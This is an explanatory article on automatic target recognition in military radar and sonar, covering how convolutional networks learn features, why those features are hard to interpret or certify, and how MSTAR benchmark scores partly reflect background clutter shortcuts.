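# Explaining and certifying learned features in military AI systems

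## Target recognition from raw sensor data

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and classifies objects of military interest, such as tanks, ships or naval mines, in sensor data. Since the mid-2010s, most new ATR research has relied on deep neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples which patterns in an image distinguish one kind of object from another. These patterns, which no engineer specifies, are called learned features. They have raised scores on the standard tests, but the people who must approve or use a system have no written account of what it relies on, which causes much of the difficulty in explaining and certifying such systems.

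*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical radar design to 1993 and describes its three stages. The first stage discards the areas of a large scene that plainly hold no target, usually by comparing the brightness of each spot with that of its surroundings. The second removes false alarms, and the third assigns each remaining object a type.

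The input depends on the sensor. An infrared camera records heat, so a running engine stands out against cool ground. Video adds a time dimension, which helps software follow an object from frame to frame, and sonar builds a picture of the seabed from echoes. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart), presented at a German aerospace congress in 2025, describes a hypothetical infrared system for a drone. The system resizes each image and feeds it to a network, which outputs a box around each target, a class and a confidence score, and a human operator then makes the decision.

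Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radar pulses that an aircraft sends out at successive points along its flight path. The delay of each echo gives the distance to the reflecting object, and the change in the echo's phase (its position within the wave's cycle) as the aircraft moves gives the object's location along the flight path. A computer combines the echoes from the whole stretch of path as if one very long antenna had received them. Each pixel of the resulting image has a strength and a phase, and ATR software often drops the phase and keeps a grey-scale image of the strength. SAR works at night and through cloud, but its images are grainy because echoes from many small reflectors inside one pixel reinforce or cancel each other.

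A SAR image of a vehicle has three regions. The vehicle is a cluster of bright points, where plates and corners send the beam straight back. The dark shadow behind it is ground that the beam could not reach. Clutter, the return from the ground and vegetation, surrounds both. The shadow's length depends on the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down. A vehicle two metres high casts a shadow of about 6.5 metres at 17 degrees and 7.5 metres at 15. The bright points are much less predictable. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a small change in viewing direction can alter which parts reflect most strongly. One tank can therefore look quite different from one image to the next.

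### Features that engineers chose

From the 1990s to the 2010s, engineers decided in advance what to measure. Some stored reference images of each vehicle from many angles, called templates, and looked for the best match. Others reduced a vehicle to its scattering centres, a short list of strongly reflecting points, each with a position and a few physical parameters, such as how its echo varies with radar frequency. Others measured texture or outline. A fairly simple classifier then sorted the measurements into vehicle types. Sonar engineers took the same approach. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the geometry of an object's bright echo and its shadow among the early features for finding mines, along with similarity to a template.

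Anyone could see what such a system measured, but according to Zhou and colleagues, it depended heavily on expert knowledge and lost any information the experts had not thought to measure. Detection, measurement and classification were also separate modules, so classification errors could not be used to improve the earlier modules.

### How a convolutional network works

A deep network takes pixels as input. Its basic unit is the neuron. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues, defines a neuron as a single unit of computation that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The weights are the multipliers in that sum. A common activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, and a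 deep network feeds the output of each layer into the next.

Most image networks use convolution, although newer designs called transformers relate distant parts of an image more directly. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and produces a weighted sum at each position. For example, a 3×3 filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) might be applied to an image patch whose rows are all (1, 1, 9), dark on the left and bright on the right. Each row contributes −1 + 0 + 9 = 8, so the weighted sum is 24.

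| Each row of the patch | Weighted sum | After the activation function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 9 | 24 | 24 |
| 5, 5, 5 (flat) | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1, 1 (mirrored) | −24 | 0 |

This filter therefore detects only vertical edges that are brighter on the right. Detecting those that are brighter on the left requires another filter.

A 3×3 filter fits in 15,876 positions on an image 128 pixels square, so a first layer with 64 filters produces about a million responses. Each filter in the second layer uses 576 weights to combine the responses of all 64. A neuron several layers later draws on thousands of first-layer responses from a wide area of the image, and can respond to an arrangement such as a row of bright points at a certain distance from the edge of a shadow.

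Training, not an engineer, sets weights such as (−1, 0, 1). Engineers collect images with correct labels and split them into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they hold back to estimate how the network will do on new images. Its score on the training images would be too high to use as that estimate. For each training image, the network outputs a probability for every class, and the loss measures how wrong that output is. A common choice of loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for a probability of 0.99.

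Gradient descent is the method for lowering the loss. It works out how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery Using Large Deep Neural Networks*, write one step as

θ ← θ − λ ∇L(f(x), y)

where θ stands for all the weights, x for an image, y for its label, f(x) for the network's output and L for the loss. The symbol ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and λ is a step size that the designer picks.

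Two such steps can produce an edge filter. Suppose that a filter's nine weights start just above zero, that λ is 0.01, and that on the patch with rows (1, 1, 9) each extra unit of response would lower the loss by one. The slope for each weight is then minus the value of the pixel under it, so the step adds a hundredth of that value to the weight. Each row of the filter becomes roughly (0.01, 0.01, 0.09). Suppose the next image belongs to a different class and contains the mirrored patch, where each extra unit of response would raise the loss by one. This step subtracts (0.09, 0.01, 0.01) from each row, leaving roughly (−0.08, 0, 0.08), which is a smaller-scale version of the edge filter from the table.

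Real training takes many thousands of steps over millions of weights, and the filters are seldom this tidy. But the calculation still has no term for what the pixels depict, so a patch of grass that helps lower the loss shapes the weights just as a gun barrel does.

### MSTAR, the standard radar test

Much of the public evidence on learned features in radar comes from one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force Research Laboratory, DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced it in 1995 and 1996, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026). The Air Force still lists it on the Sensor Data Management System's *Available Data* page.

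The usual version covers ten vehicles: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) reports that the radar resolved detail down to one foot and that the images cover each vehicle from all sides. At that resolution, a seven-metre tank spans little more than twenty distinguishable points along its length.

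In the standard test, researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on 3,671 images and tested it on 3,203. It classified 99.1% of the test images correctly, with about 29 errors. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, methods with hand-designed features scored between 90% and 97.2% from 2001 to 2015, and deep networks have scored between 98.5% and 99.95% since 2016.

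These accuracies are high, but the test is easy because two degrees of depression change a shadow by only about a metre, the same individual vehicles generally appear in both sets, and the clutter around the vehicles contributes to the score. Zhou and colleagues themselves think the highest accuracies often reflect tuning to the dataset more than practical performance.

### Why armed forces moved to learned features

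Mine hunting makes a better case for deep networks than a gain of a few points on MSTAR, which would probably not have been reason enough to use them. Underwater vehicles now survey the seabed with synthetic aperture sonar, which applies the principle of SAR to sound and shows detail down to centimetres. They bring back more images than people can cheaply inspect. Svenmarck and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers placed dummy mines, mine-like objects, other man-made objects and rocks on the seabed at several sites. A deep network detected more of the mine shapes than a traditional classifier did and raised fewer false alarms. Lowering a detection threshold finds more mines but also raises more false alarms, so it could not have produced this result.

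Navies also want the recognition to happen on board. *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* (Dugelay, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes work at NATO's maritime research centre on vehicles that act on their own sonar data during a mission and keep people out of the minefield. The centre trained small convolutional networks from scratch on a decade of its own sonar images and found that it could also apply them to other sonars. Hand-designed features may have to be redesigned for a new sensor, but engineers can often reuse a network's weights or retrain it on new images.

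Skilled people are also scarce. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that an analyst may need months of training and years of practice to tell military vehicles apart in SAR images. *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* reports that very small networks matched and even surpassed a human expert at classifying sonar targets.

### Where the technology stands in 2025 and 2026

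The newest results are strong when the test data resemble the training data and uneven otherwise. Moore and colleagues trained networks on sonar images from two sea areas and tested them on images from a third. Their best network, with 58 million weights, reached an average precision of 89.5 out of 100, a measure that rewards finding targets without raising false alarms. Two small networks from earlier sonar research, one with under a million weights, reached only 55 and 57 on the same test. This suggests that small networks can perform poorly in new waters, though it does not refute the expert-level result for tiny networks, which came from different data.

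Moore and colleagues also found that networks performed best when pretrained on ordinary photographs rather than on radar or ultrasound images. Pretraining on photographs raised one large network's average precision from 20 to 79. Some of the features in a sonar mine detector may therefore have first been learned for classifying photographs.

Labelled military data remain scarce. Kwon and colleagues worked with 1,170 sonar images and still detected about 91% of the mine-like objects, though this figure is rough because their test set held only 86 image patches. Simulation is one way to address the shortage. Sandia has described an on-board SAR identifier for 34 military ground vehicles that needs no real images for training.

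Radar researchers have adapted general-purpose models that handle both text and images, and Ramirez and colleagues reached 98% accuracy on MSTAR vehicles with one. ATRNet-STAR is a harder dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes, and it scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes but only 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland sites. Guessing would give 2.5%, so some of what the network learned carries over to new scenes, but far too little to rely on.

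A test score is not permission to field a system, and the approvals are separate from one another. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets set requirements, usually for safety, while qualification is the finding that a product performs as its military customer specified. Chomsky reports in *Airbus, Singapore obtain full certification of automatic air-to-air refuelling on A330 MRTT* that Spain's aerospace institute certified automatic refuelling on an Airbus tanker after a qualification and flight-test campaign. A legal review determines whether international law permits the use of a new weapon, and a recognition system that is safe to fly and performs to specification could still be part of a weapon that fails this review.

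## Why learned features are hard to explain

A recognition system is opaque when nobody can trace its decisions to reasons that a person can understand and check. An official reviewing such a system may ask why it labelled an object a T-72 tank and get no useful answer. Opacity can come from secrecy, from the reviewer's lack of training, or from a mismatch between the network's computation and human concepts.

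One obstacle is secrecy. A supplier may withhold its code for commercial reasons, and a government may classify it. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan (2025) expects military AI systems to stay highly classified, which makes outside evaluation difficult. A reviewer with the right clearance and contract can still get access to all the code, and an engineer can help if the reviewer lacks the training to understand it.

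A network computes weighted sums of pixel values, while a person thinks about turrets, barrels and shadows. Even a competent engineer with all the code and weights may be unable to translate between the two. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers can define an image-recognition network in under 100 lines of code and inspect every weight after training. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

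### The objection that every step is known

Some engineers reject the term "black box". Allioux (2019), writing for Earthcube, a French image-analysis company with defence customers, called it a misconception that arises because networks learn instead of being designed. He argued that an expert can explain every step, from convolution to backpropagation, which computes the slopes for gradient descent.

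An edge filter whose three rows are each (−1, 0, 1) gives 24 on a patch whose three rows are each (1, 1, 9). Anyone can check that sum, but it is the same whether the bright column is a gun barrel, a fence or the side of a hull. Writing out a whole network's score in this way produces millions of correct products but still does not show which property of the scene decided the output.

Allioux partly concedes this, admitting that it is hard to put the explanation in terms relevant to a client, who may not see why neuron activations matter to him. He also lists what an aircraft detector learns: wings, fuselage, tail, engine, any colour, and a size between about 10 and 80 metres. Such a list would be very useful to a reviewer, but it does not follow from knowing the steps. Gradient descent would also keep runway markings as a feature if they lowered the loss, so someone has to check the list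 against the network. His better argument is that representative tests establish performance whether or not anyone can explain the network. That supports relying on predictability, but it does not make the network any easier to explain.

### Size and compressibility

The sonar network that performed best in Moore and colleagues' tests has 58 million weights. Someone reading one weight per second would need nearly two years, nonstop, to read them all. Svenmarck and colleagues think that even a network that steers a car, with several hundred thousand parameters, has too many to interpret easily.

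Some very large systems have short descriptions, so size alone does not show that a network is hard to explain. Physicists summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording therefore ask whether a network is compressible. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Networks that classify ordinary photographs do not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions are no easier to understand.

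Lillicrap and Kording suspect that learned features are hard to explain because the weights store a great many particular facts about how things in the world look, and those facts may have no short summary. A radar network might be easier to compress, since telling ten military vehicles apart is easier than recognising everyday objects. But they report that even networks trained on ten handwritten digits are hard to compress into a form people can read.

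### Features spread over neurons, and superposition

A network is harder to inspect when its neurons each respond to more than one pattern. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and we plot their outputs as a point on a plane. A row of bright spots in the image moves that point by (0.8, 0.6), and a long shadow moves it by (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so the layer keeps the patterns separate. But both neurons change with both patterns, so someone looking at one neuron at a time would see a mixture. Someone who knew the directions could read off each pattern, but training a network does not reveal them.

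A neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is polysemantic. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes one in a model that handles images and text. The neuron was highly active for both circles and squares but mostly inactive for an image with only a triangle. An inspector who sees high activity in that neuron cannot tell from it which shape is present.

Superposition makes learned features even harder to explain. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data, such as a network with five features to store in two dimensions.

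Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three colours stored in two dimensions. Their numbers work equally well for three radar patterns: a row of bright points (A), a long shadow (B) and rough grass (C). Each pattern gets a direction, 120 degrees from the others:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer stores the sum of the directions of the patterns that are present. To read a pattern back, a later layer multiplies the stored sum by that pattern's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds the products, and sets a negative total to 0.

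| Patterns present | Stored point | Readings for A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A single pattern is recovered perfectly. Two together are each recovered at half strength, an effect known as interference, and all three together look like an empty scene. Different combinations of strengths can also give the same point. For example, pattern A at one-third strength gives (1/3, 0), and so does A at full strength with B and C each at two-thirds.

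Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that these collisions disappear if no more than two of the three patterns are ever present together. Most patterns are absent from most images, and this sparsity lets a network pack many of them into few neurons with few collisions. Even without collisions, the neurons are hard for an inspector to interpret, because neither coordinate in the example stands for any one pattern.

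How much of this happens in large networks is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since the right-angled directions above produce them without any overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features, not by the behaviour of single neurons. Either way, a reviewer of a radar system faces much the same practical difficulty, because looking at neurons one by one does not give a list of what the network detects.

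### Interactions across layers and between training runs

Even a feature that responds to only one pattern has no fixed effect on the output, because later layers combine it with other features. For example, a neuron might add the responses of a bright-row detector and a shadow detector, each of which is 1 when its pattern is present and 0 otherwise, and then subtract 1.5. The result is 0.5 when both patterns are present but -0.5 when only one is, and the activation function sets negative values to 0. Removing either pattern therefore removes the whole response, so each seems fully responsible for it, and there is no obviously right way to divide the credit between them.

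Strong activity can also turn out not to matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that one part of a network may respond strongly at its own layer, but other parts may suppress its effect later on. Conversely, if a network carries the same information in two places, removing one copy may change nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the information was unimportant.

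A further complication is that the same data can produce different networks. Training usually starts from random weights, and more than one set of features can lead to the same accuracy. Suppose that two cues, shadow length s and the layout of bright points p, each equal 1 for a tank and 0 for a truck on every test image. A network could then compute

score = w·s + (1 − w)·p

for any w between 0 and 1. Since s and p always agree, every choice of w gives the same score on every image. With w = 1 the network uses only the shadow, and with w = 0 only the bright points. The test cannot tell these networks apart, but sloping ground changes the length of a shadow and could make one of them fail.

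Real networks are more complicated than this, but Barez and colleagues confirm that two networks can give the same output through different internal algorithms. They find reasonable evidence that separately trained networks develop similar recurring patterns of computation, but weaker evidence that their internal representations match. An explanation of a trained network may therefore not hold after engineers retrain it, even if the images are similar and the accuracy stays the same.

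### How far researchers can take a network apart

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made progress on decomposition, mostly with language models. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, broke the weights of a four-layer language model into almost 10,000 simple parts. On average, the model needed about 205 of them at each position in a text. Many of the parts had a recognisable job, such as responding to the word "it" or to words like "and" and "or". The researchers also edited the model by hand, which changed how it predicted emotions in the way they intended.

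The model has 67 million weights, slightly more than the sonar network, so a recogniser's size need not rule out this kind of analysis. But the parts do not yet account for everything. When the researchers switched off those that seemed unnecessary, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on the method. When they searched long enough for the most damaging combination of these parts to switch off, they found one that ruined the output. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should survive every such search, but some of the parts they switched off probably mattered.

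Another approach replaces parts of the network with a more readable stand-in. Barez and colleagues report that, for an 18-layer language model, the stand-in's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. They also warn that failing to find a mechanism in the stand-in does not show that the original lacks it. A reviewer who found no reliance on grass in a radar recogniser's stand-in therefore could not conclude that the recogniser itself does not rely on it.

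Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating overlapping features, can also give inconsistent results. When researchers retrain one from a different random start, they often recover fewer than half of the same features, though some experiments show much better agreement.

People can also find meaning where there is none. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in a language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the feature described.

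Much less of this work concerns the networks that process radar images. The study of circuits, groups of connected features that perform a task together, began with convolutional networks, but Barez and colleagues say that large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks remain limited. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes one smaller result, a method by Hesse and colleagues that splits a mixed channel (the set of responses from a single filter) into several channels that each respond to one concept. The method could be useful for a radar network, but splitting one channel falls far short of explaining a whole recogniser.

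### Radar and sonar images

A person can at least look at the area of a photograph that mattered to the model and say what is there. This is much harder with radar images. *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning* (2025) lists strong speckle noise, weak texture and blurred object boundaries among the obstacles. Allioux's wings, fuselage and tail are easy to point to in a satellite photograph, but *MTSGL* (2025), a paper on recognising aircraft in SAR images, describes unclear outlines and a broken-up appearance.

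SAR images also have an unfamiliar geometry. Zhou and colleagues include layover and multipath among the effects that complicate them. Layover occurs because radar places each echo by its travel time, and the top of an object can be closer to the radar than its base. At a depression angle of 17 degrees, the top of a two-metre vehicle appears about 0.6 metres too close to the radar, which is two resolution cells in MSTAR. Multipath occurs when a pulse bounces off several surfaces before it returns. The longer trip puts a bright point where there may be no part of the vehicle.

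A network may learn to use such a point, which is reasonable if the point recurs reliably for one type of vehicle. An analyst who sees that the decision depended on an apparently empty spot may think the network has made a mistake. A radar physicist might recognise the double bounce, so some of the difficulty comes from the analyst's lack of training rather than a mismatch between the network's features and human concepts. But even an expert may not have a name for every combination of echoes that a network uses. Sonar poses a similar problem, and pretraining on photographs can make the features harder to explain, because some may have responded to fur or window frames before they helped to find mines.

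### Transparency and related terms

Discussions of military AI use several words for what opacity takes away. It helps to give each a separate meaning.

| Term | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency | A given person has access to information about the system, such as its code, weights, training data and test records |
| Interpretability | A person can follow how the model turns inputs into outputs by inspecting the model itself |
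| Explainability | Someone can give an account of why the system produced a certain output, in terms the recipient can use |
| Predictability | A person can foresee how the system will perform under stated conditions |
| Traceability | Records link an output to the software version, data and processing steps behind it |

Defence sources do not use these meanings, or any others, consistently. Svenmarck and colleagues use "transparency" for both models simple enough to inspect and systems that explain their recommendations. The US National Academies, in a report that Marijan cites, divide it into a live display of what the system is doing and an explanation afterwards. In the US-led political declaration on military AI, the word refers to methods, data sources and documents that defence personnel can audit. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, American diplomats used it to mean governments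 informing one another. A supplier asked for transparency could therefore provide documents when the operator wanted a reason for each detection.

The meaning of "interpretability" varies too. For Marijan it concerns whether the people operating a system understand it, whereas Svenmarck and colleagues treat it mainly as a property of certain models, such as short lists of rules. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who said he was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability". He meant that he wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every neuron does, which is closer to partial interpretability than to record-keeping. Marijan also discusses the work of the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who prefers "understandability" because it takes account of what the human can grasp.

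A person may be able to trace each of a model's decisions without understanding the model as a whole. A decision tree, for example, sorts images by asking one yes-or-no question after another. A balanced tree with ten thousand nodes has about 5,000 possible endpoints, yet a single image reaches one after twelve or thirteen questions. Anyone can write out the path for that image, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind or predict its answers without running it. Svenmarck and colleagues consider even trees for toy problems hard to interpret. The path also explains the decision only if its questions are meaningful to an analyst. "Is the shadow longer than six metres?" gives an analyst a reason, while "Is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.3?" is as uninformative as a weighted sum.

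When a developer hands over a network's code, weights, training images and a log of every test, the system is transparent to the reviewer and its outputs are traceable. But the reviewer still cannot say why the network labelled a certain truck a tank. More documentation would not help, because the reviewer already has all the information.

The hardest case is a device whose behaviour people can predict but not explain. Engineers might chart a recogniser's errors by range, viewing angle and weather so thoroughly that operators know when to trust it. According to Marijan, Nathan Wood thinks this is enough for ethical and legal use, because a commander needs to know when the system will and won't work, and to act on that knowledge. Marijan replies that after a possible war crime, investigators need some explainability to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person was at fault.

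Wood's position is reasonable, since soldiers already rely on equipment they could not explain. However, it depends on the error chart covering the conditions the system will meet, and engineers who do not know which features a network uses may not know which conditions to chart. Marijan gives the example of moving a reconnaissance system from Ukraine to a desert. Shaya's network for civilian vehicles got most images wrong outside the simple scenes it had trained on, and an operator could not have predicted this from an error chart of those scenes, however detailed.

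## Recognition that relies on the background instead of the target

Networks that fail in new places have often learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but does not belong to the target. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image networks that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's usual rate.

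Training reinforces shortcuts because they lower the loss. Suppose a network has to tell tanks from trucks, and the bright points on one tank make the odds 4 to 1 in favour of "tank", a probability of 0.80 and a loss of 0.22. The tanks in the training images happen to stand on darker grass than the trucks, and dark grass multiplies the odds by 5. A network that uses both cues reaches odds of 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05, so gradient descent strengthens the grass feature. The feature also helps on test images from the same site. At a new site, the same tank may stand on bright grass, which divides the odds by 5. The odds drop to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 0.44, and the network classifies the tank as a truck, although it would have been correct using the bright points alone.

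Geirhos and colleagues show in a small experiment why an ordinary test misses this. They trained a network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new drawings with the same layout but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned locations. A network that counted white pixels would also have passed the ordinary test, since the moons were smaller. Only test data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish these rules. More data of the same kind may not help. Geirhos and colleagues find that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

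### The story of the tanks and the weather

The best-known example of a shortcut is a military story that probably never happened. In the usual version, army researchers trained a network to find tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions dating back to the early 1990s, found no primary source for the story. The versions differ on which army was involved, the number of photographs, and whether the network had learned clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed.

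The story probably began with a question at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that the network only distinguished bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right. Kanal and Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, and Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related study from 1962 describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so their network may have been unable to make the mistake in the story.

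However, much the same thing has been documented in radar. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, examined the ready-made image files that many researchers use instead of MSTAR's raw data. In these files, at a depression angle of 30 degrees, the ground around the BRDM-2 scout car is much brighter than the ground around the 2S1 howitzer. A network trained on the files reached 97.2% accuracy. The researchers then made new test images from the raw data and balanced the contrast, which removed the brightness cue. Accuracy fell to 65.3%.

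The change in image processing may account for some of that fall, since networks tend to do worse on images prepared differently from their training set. When Geng and colleagues balanced the training images as well, the average rose back to 88.5%, and the best of ten runs reached 93.2%. Both are below the original 97.2%, so brightness had probably raised that score.

### Early masking experiments on MSTAR

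Researchers can test for reliance on the background by covering part of each image and measuring how accuracy changes. The MSTAR radar image dataset is an obvious candidate for this test. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that its training and test images show the vehicles from almost the same directions and against the same background. All the scenes are flat grassland, but grass differs in height, density and water content, which changes how it reflects radar. If each vehicle type stood on its own patch of grass, a model could identify the vehicle from the patch.

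Researchers have known about this problem for more than twenty years. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by exploiting clutter shared between the training and test images. They warned against assuming that such scores would hold in real conditions. Deep networks came to dominate the field only a decade later, so the problem lies in the data at least as much as in deep learning. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) reviewed the methods tested on MSTAR and pointed out the dataset's weaknesses. According to Geng and colleagues, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf wanted a new benchmark with hidden test labels.

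Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, complained that deep-learning researchers had ignored the correlation. Most of them cropped the images to the centre, which removed much but not all of the clutter. Shaya reports that a network Zhou's team trained on clutter alone classified over 40% of images correctly, against 10% by chance.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues took a network trained on whole MSTAR images and blackened the target, the shadow or the clutter in the test images.

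| Visible in the test image | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Target, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Removing the clutter reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle. For the BTR-70 personnel carrier, the network was right 70% of the time when given only the clutter and 6% of the time when given only the vehicle.

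The network was not trained on images with blacked-out regions, so the drop from 98% to 33% reflects both the loss of useful information and the unfamiliar input. For example, the network "recognised" the ZIL-131 truck from clutter alone 97% of the time, which accounts for nearly 10 of the 23 points in the table, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may default to "ZIL" when it is uncertain. Blackening the shadow also changes an image less than blackening any other region, because shadow is already dark.

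### Training without the vehicle

Shaya avoided the problem of strange inputs by training a separate network for each kind of masked image. All of the networks used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional design, and were pretrained on photographs. Some were then trained on whole images, some on images with a square around the vehicle set to zero, and others on only the contents of the square. Each result is an average over three training runs.

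The design removes several ways the background images could contain information about the vehicle. The square is the same size for every vehicle in a dataset, so it does not reveal the vehicle's size. Shaya adjusted each image's contrast using only the visible pixels, so a strongly reflecting vehicle could not darken the grass around it. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR, the dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, are not always centred, so the square's position might itself be a clue. To check this, Shaya trained another network on the outline of the square alone.

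| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle square only | Outline of square only | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | not needed | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% accuracy on MSTAR came from images showing only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around a blank square of 96 by 96 pixels. Shrinking the square to 64 by 64, which can leave the end of a long shadow visible, raised accuracy slightly, to 74.9%, so leftover shadow explains little of the result. A small network trained from scratch, with no pretraining on photographs, still reached 61.8% with the larger square.

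*ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer dataset, argues that MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that recognition is solved, but its own standard test has the same weakness. The 63.3% is about 25 times chance, and the square's outline explains very little of it. A likely reason is that the test splits the images at random. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so many test images probably show a vehicle on the same patch of ground as a training image.

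The 73.3% accuracy of a network trained only on MSTAR backgrounds shows how much information the backgrounds contain about the vehicle's type, not how much of recognition comes from them. A network that can also see the vehicle may use less of that information. The 98.5% accuracy for the vehicle square shows that the vehicle and its immediate surroundings are nearly sufficient on their own.

The change of scene gives better evidence that networks do use the background. The networks were trained on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on the other three scenes. The background-only network fell from 75.6% on held-out images of the training scenes to 6.9%, barely above the outline control. The network given whole images scored 22.8%, while the one given only the vehicle square scored 30.8% and did better in all three new scenes. If the whole-image network had ignored the background, hiding it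 should have made little difference.

But 30.8% is still a very poor score for a network that scored 94.7% on the training scenes, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the reason may be that the "vehicle only" squares still contain a lot of background. The median box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45 pixels and the square 80 by 80, so about two-thirds of the square is usually ground or shadow. The training data were also narrow, with bare-soil images for only 11 of the 40 vehicle types, so the network had seen the other 29 only on sandstone.

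Shaya tested whether a network pretrained on radar images pays more attention to vehicles than one pretrained on photographs. The test used SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data so that others can adapt it). Its developers hid parts of about 180,000 SAR images and trained it to fill them in. SARATR-X was about as accurate as ConvNeXt on whole images. With the vehicle removed, it was more accurate than ConvNeXt in every run, scoring 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR.

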